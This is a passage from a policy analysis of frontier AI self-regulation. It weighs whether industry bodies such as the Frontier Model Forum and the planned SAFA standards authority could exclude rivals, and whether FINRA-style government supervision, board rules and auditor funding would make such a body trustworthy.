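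Unlike the rating agencies, the FMF publishes its criteria, and its members have no legal privilege that others lack. The rating agencies are a closer precedent for the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards authority that would certify outside auditors. If a law then required every developer to use a certified auditor, those companies would help choose who inspects their rivals.

Gomez's second precedent is a 1985 exemption from European competition law for the car industry. Manufacturers had argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced their cars because modern vehicles were complex and safety-critical. The exemption resembles the AI developers' request for an antitrust waiver, since in both cases safety was the reason for relaxing competition law. It is a weaker guide to safety standards themselves, because companies can agree on those without controlling who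 sells their products.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, including models that customers can run privately. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, reported Gomez's view that American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos had "woken everyone up". A government that shares his worry about relying on American providers has a reason to buy from Cohere. Strict standards would probably also be harder for Cohere to meet than for most companies, since SaferAI gave its safety framework the lowest score of the twelve it graded.

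In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, started a public letter defending open-weight models. When Cohere signed it, co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that people who use the technology must control it, or it would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control", according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, so it benefits when more companies train and run models.

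However, both critics and members of the FMF signed the letter. By the time it had 77 signatories, they included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the FMF's six members, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The letter called distillation, or training on another model's answers, a "widely used technique" and said the courts should deal with unlawful uses. A month earlier, the FMF's director had called for action against distillation that breaches a competitor's terms. The two positions can be reconciled, because the letter didn't defend unlawful copying, but they suggest that the members have no common plan to shut out open-weight rivals.

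Anthropic, a notable exception, didn't sign, and one of its executives called distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to The Logic. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose business to a cheap imitation. But it has not asked for open-weight models to be outlawed, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it agrees with Nvidia on that question.

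Meta objects to joint action more generally. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that competition and liability give companies enough reason to act individually on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). This is doubtful for the worst harms because, as Thomas points out, a company expects to be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't make it careful enough. Meta would have more to change than its main rivals under a strict common standard, since it got a lower grade than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the latest *AI Safety Index*. Yet Meta has been an FMF member since 2024, so it can't claim to have no say in the FMF's standards.

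Meta's attitude makes a cartel less likely, because companies that agreed to slow down or charge more would lose customers to a large rival that refused. Hoffman (2026) makes a similar argument in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* and adds that fierce competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. This answers only part of Gomez's complaint, because a burdensome rule that companies get written into law binds their competitors whether or not those competitors cooperate.

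Meta and Nvidia are also powerful enough to block such a rule. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Small open-weight developers have no comparable influence, and they benefit from Meta's and Nvidia's influence only while they share the two companies' interests.

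### Exempting small developers

Legislators can protect small firms by applying a rule only above a certain size. New York's RAISE Act covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With that threshold, the firm earning $100 million in the example would pay nothing. The cost would be highest relative to revenue for a company just above the threshold, where $20 million is about 4 percent of revenue. That is a fifth of the share the small firm would otherwise have paid. However, a company earning $490 million might limit its growth to stay exempt.

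Thresholds of this kind are evidence against the view that leading developers want safety rules mainly to shut out rivals, since a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would presumably want the rules to cover smaller rivals too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which has the same revenue threshold, and Thomas notes that Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation would also use financial criteria to decide which companies to cover.

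But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it earns anything. DeepSeek and Mistral probably don't have to publish frameworks under SB 53, although their models got the worst possible score for refusing dangerous virology questions. The exemption therefore protects competition without raising the minimum safety standard.

A threshold based on computing power would cover a start-up with a large model and no revenue. Thomas suggests including any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that only a handful of models had passed by July 2026. One problem is that this threshold measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do. Distillation makes the problem worse because it lets a small model acquire some of a larger one's abilities with much less computing. Thomas would let the supervising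 agency add companies that had evidently structured themselves to avoid the rules, and eventually replace the threshold with a test of capabilities.

A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger more closely, but a small developer would have to test its model to find out whether the rule applied. Testing would bring back part of the cost that the exemption was meant to remove. Free, ready-made tests would reduce that cost, and a public agency could run them for companies that lack the staff.

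Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies pay. Thomas warns that established firms would want to set it to their own advantage, and he would leave the decision to the government. In his plan, foreign companies would have to follow the American rules without a vote or a board seat. He argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write the rules, and that foreigners can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral would be excluded too. Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules would then be literally true for Cohere, even though the rules might be good.

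### What evidence would show exclusion?

Customers or governments could turn FMF membership into a barrier by requiring it of their suppliers. The clearest evidence that leading firms were keeping competitors out would be a capable company that met the FMF's published criteria and was refused, or a document in which members discussed a standard's effect on a competitor. Without such evidence, researchers could compare how many companies start or stop developing models before and after a rule takes effect, ideally in places with different rules. They would also have to check whether companies stopped because of compliance costs, since a start-up that ran out of money for other reasons may blame regulation.

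The FMF's voluntary standards have not kept new competitors out of the market, whether or not its members meant them to. Since the FMF's launch, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models), all founded in 2023, have released models that compete with its members' products. None of them has joined the FMF. The Logic reports that most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese developers.

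That is weaker evidence about binding rules, because those in California and the EU have been enforceable for less than a year and New York's are not yet in force. Chinese developers are also a poor test of American rules, because they can build a business at home whatever California requires.

The market could also be concentrated for reasons unrelated to safety standards. Brookings describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers of the models on which others build their applications. The same three companies are planning the new standards authority, so the suspicion is understandable. But if a newcomer needs billions of dollars for computing, there would probably be only a few companies at the frontier even without safety rules.

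A barrier is more likely to show up among smaller companies. If American start-ups stopped adapting open-weight models once a testing rule covered those models, while similar companies elsewhere continued, that would be strong evidence that the rule keeps competitors out. An unusual number of developers with revenue just below $500 million would also be a warning sign, although it would show that companies were avoiding the rule, not that it had driven them out.

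## Would government supervision make an industry body trustworthy?

Leading firms that write their own rules could make them too weak or use them against smaller rivals. A government agency with power over the rules could prevent both. Most American proposals for this kind of supervision of an AI industry body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms and which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees.

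### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm can't trade securities in the United States unless it belongs to FINRA. More than 3,000 firms are members, according to Thomas, and industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that dislikes a rule can't escape it by leaving, as it could with a voluntary safety body.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. If all 22 vote and the industry governors agree, they still need two public governors to win.

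FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them and can rewrite them itself. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions first go through public comment, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

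### Two failures under supervision

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was responsible for policing dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers in many leading shares almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost at least $250 to the gap, when competition might have cut the loss to $125.

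The SEC later found that the NASD had not enforced its rules properly. According to Thomas, the SEC responded to the scandal by requiring a more diverse board, with seats for the public. But the two economists had found the pattern before either regulator acted on it. They could do so because they had data on the dealers' quotes, whereas outsiders have no comparable data on how AI developers test their models.

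Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, reflects worse on the model. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, and the SEC had received detailed warnings about him for years. This weakens Thomas's suggestion that a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the fraud collapsed.

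A supervisor is most useful if it doesn't depend on the industry body for its information. Suppose each misses 30 percent of serious breaches. If they investigate independently, only 9 percent escape both. If the supervisor just reads the industry body's reports, about 30 percent escape both, because the supervisor catches almost nothing that the industry body missed.

Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with alternatives and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC would have to do much more work itself if it abandoned the model. Critics still complain that FINRA is not transparent enough and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

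### From a supervised regulator to SAFA

In April 2026, Thomas proposed that Congress set up a new agency and make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under it. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) become that organisation, with outside directors on its board. In his example, a model that scored above a threshold on a biological test would need further tests before release. If the company released it without them, the FMF could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law.

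Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure. Under Google's plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become mandatory for releasing a model in the United States.

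On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, with the power to slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). The new regulator would have reported to the SEC.

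The draft order for a public-private regulator then stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed new regulation. Stan adds that it did not win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it got further involved. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

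The companies first sought a body with federal oversight, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, that they set up SAFA to escape a supervisor. Companies risk little by asking for regulation that nobody expects to happen, but the Treasury's backing in July made this plan look realistic. Still, the companies are now planning a body that no public authority can correct.

### What SAFA would do

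李 gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors.

Turning promises into specific practices could be especially useful, because many safety frameworks are too vague for an outsider to show that a company broke them. If SAFA defined "severe" risk by a particular test result, a company could no longer decide what the word meant after seeing its own results. But if the three founders write the definition, they could set it so that their current models already pass.

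The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, already does some of this, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources and want to add their own tests. The companies also have not decided who can join, and Stan reports that they have not specified SAFA's enforcement powers.

At first, SAFA would probably not evaluate models from Meta or many open-weight developers. Its standards could apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write. Some people in the industry worry that open-weight developers would then face rules they had no part in writing.

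The people under consideration for leading roles come from both political parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

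Well-known outsiders would give SAFA credibility, but their independence would depend on who could dismiss them. Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. That might well disqualify him from a public seat on a board that followed FINRA's rules, although an adviser doesn't need to meet that standard.

One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern. The FMF's history somewhat supports this doubt, since three of its four founders now want a second organisation to do things the FMF could have done if its members had given it the power.

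### The White House accord and SAFA's present status

Five days after the report about SAFA, its three founders and three other companies signed the White House accord on AI safety. The one-page accord sets out four levels of checks, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord.

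The signatories and the administration seem to disagree about what comes next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. If Congress later cites the accord as a reason not to act, that would be a clear case of an industry agreement forestalling legislation.

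Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), which supervises FINRA. By mid-October the task force had a 120-day clock and had told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

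Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The article mainly covers an outside expert's recommendations, so it is weak evidence of what the White House intends.

The six companies in the accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SAFA had apparently not launched by early December 2026, though it was not yet behind its founders' timetable.

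The accord now covers some of SAFA's intended work, and more companies back it, including Meta and xAI. SAFA could still be useful to the accord, because an audit is of little use until someone decides who is qualified to do it and what they should check. But the task force could make those decisions instead, leaving SAFA with little to do.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, but even he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

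### Who should pay the testers?

Auditors who depend on AI developers for their income may be lenient with them. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider credit-rating agencies the closest precedent, because the companies they rated also paid them. The 2008 financial crisis undermined public trust in that arrangement.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it fails a model, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will switch to another auditor, an expected loss of $5 million. If it passes a dangerous model, there is a 10 percent chance that the mistake will be discovered and cost it $30 million, an expected loss of $3 million. The auditor therefore expects to lose less money by passing a dangerous model than by failing it.

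If an independent body assigns the auditors and developers can't replace them, failing the model costs the auditor nothing, while passing it still has an expected cost of $3 million. The developer can still pay for the audit, because the problem was its power to choose the auditor. Under the accord, however, the companies are to hire the auditors. SAFA could help by withdrawing its certificates from lenient auditors, but its founders would then influence the careers of the people who audit them.

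Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separate organisations, each with its own funding, to define safety, maintain shared testing tools and evaluate models. In their view, AI companies shouldn't fund the organisation that defines safety, and an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain the tools. SAFA would define safety, at least in part, and certify the evaluators, and it might also test models itself.

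Thomas is less worried about industry money, provided that no company can threaten to withdraw it. The law would set upper and lower limits on his proposed charge on computing providers. FINRA's size gives it similar protection. If its 3,000 members paid equal fees, losing one would cost it about 0.03 percent of that income, and the firm that left would have to stop trading. A body with three equal funders would lose a third of its income if one left. Thomas's charge would work for a compulsory regulator, but a voluntary body like SAFA cannot impose one.

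### Problems that FINRA does not have

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy set out five questions that any FINRA for AI would have to answer.

| Question | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would fund their own regulator, and public board members can acquire conflicts of interest over time |
| National security | Tests would produce dangerous secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies |
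| Legitimacy | Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that companies fund |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what testers see, and most of the experts work for companies |
| Measurement | Tests become outdated, results are uncertain, and models change after testing |

A supervisor with legal powers could help most with independence and access, by keeping public members in the majority and requiring developers to hand over their models. But supervision might make it harder for the body to gain legitimacy abroad, because answering to the US government could make it look even more like an instrument of American policy.

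Safety would still be hard to measure under government supervision. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker kept the required records, but an AI examiner who runs 500 test questions may still not know whether a model would help an attacker who asked in a different way. Government approval of a poor test would only make its results look more reliable than they are.

### Who should sit on the board?

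The FMF gives each member company a seat on its board, and Thomas originally proposed the same for an AI regulator, with independent directors added. By July he was instead proposing that member companies elect a smaller group of industry governors, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three.

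Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, to keep politicians from replacing the board. A new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice.

Thomas wants independent governors whom both sides respect, but his rule also lets the industry reject people it fears. With five industry governors, three could block any candidate. A majority of outsiders is less reassuring if the companies had to accept each of them. Letting the supervisor fill a seat after, say, two rejections would weaken the companies' veto, but it would also give politicians more influence.

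### What the supervisor should be able to do

Without pressure, an industry body's best strategy may be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. Thomas compares two ways of preventing this. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's self-regulatory organization to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules directly. Thomas would let an AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry body's proposal was inadequate.

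The supervisor could also punish developers directly and penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. That would supply the outside threat that the nuclear industry's self-regulator had and the chemical industry's programme lacked. The SRO would handle most cases itself by examining companies and ordering extra tests or closer monitoring, leaving large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the supervisor.

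The Constitution also requires some supervision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't let a private body make binding law without government control. Thomas notes that the government must approve an SRO's rules, and that some courts expect the government to be able to change those rules too. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind horse racing's self-regulator because the supervising agency had too little power over the self-regulator's rules. Congress then gave the agency more power. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

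SAFA avoids this objection by having no legal power. Companies can agree by contract to follow its standards and even to pay penalties, within the limits of antitrust law. But SAFA could not impose those standards on a company that refused to join. If Congress later made the standards compulsory, it would also have to add a supervisor.

### Can anyone trust the supervisor?

Government supervision is only as independent as the agency doing it. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so the supervisor's attitude will change with the party in power. He would therefore rely mainly on the SRO's board for independence. He thinks the SEC has experience supervising SROs but lacks the technical knowledge and secure facilities to test dangerous models. CAISI has the expertise but has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to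 a White House office.

Law professor Stavros Gadinis goes further in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), arguing that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. The government's temporary block on Anthropic's models supports his worry, because a supervisor with that much discretion could favor friendly companies.

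But someone also has to make companies accept independent audits. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. A purely voluntary arrangement would be least able to reach the developers with the weakest safety practices. Gadinis's proposal could work alongside a law that required audits but let an independent board choose the standards. That would give the White House much less control than Bessent's plan would.

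Other critics think self-regulation needs more government involvement. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses that AI companies' decisions must be made to serve the public interest. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute accepts a narrow role for financial self-regulatory organizations but argues that they can't replace public oversight (Steele, 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). Nguyen is more optimistic, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other interested groups take part.

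Steele's position fits FINRA's record best. FINRA does much of the routine work that a public agency would otherwise do, but it operates within securities law and under an agency that can act against brokers itself. The companies' plan for SAFA largely leaves out both such a law and such an agency, so SAFA would have FINRA's structure but little of its power.

### SAFA against a checklist

The table compares FINRA with what the press has reported about SAFA.

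| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as reported | Verdict on SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all serious competitors | Every brokerage firm must join | Three founders; Meta and many open-weight developers outside the first round | Absent |
| Independent majority on the board | 12 public governors out of 22 | No reported rule on who sits on the board | Unknown |
| Access to what it needs to inspect | Staff examine member firms | Would support outside tests, but no reported right to demand a model | Unknown |
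| Publication of findings | Publishes disciplinary actions | Would set incident-reporting rules; no reported duty to tell the public | Unknown |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and permanent bans | Powers not set out | Unknown |
| Public override | The SEC can change rules and hear appeals | No government oversight | Absent |

SAFA isn't certain to have any of the six features, but four of the gaps could be due to how early the plan is. The founders could fill several of them without waiting for Congress by giving outsiders most of the board seats, promising to publish every failed audit, and signing contracts that let SAFA inspect their models and fine them. If they launched SAFA without doing any of this, it would be fair to infer that they didn't want it to constrain them.

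Coverage and public override are harder to achieve, because the founders can't force a rival to join or give a government agency legal authority over SAFA. Thomas describes a partial solution that needs no new law. The Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and the president could use it to sponsor an early version of the SRO. CAISI would approve the SRO's testing guidelines, and the government would buy AI only from developers that followed them. That would pressure any company that wants federal contracts, but not DeepSeek or a start-up that sells only to private customers.
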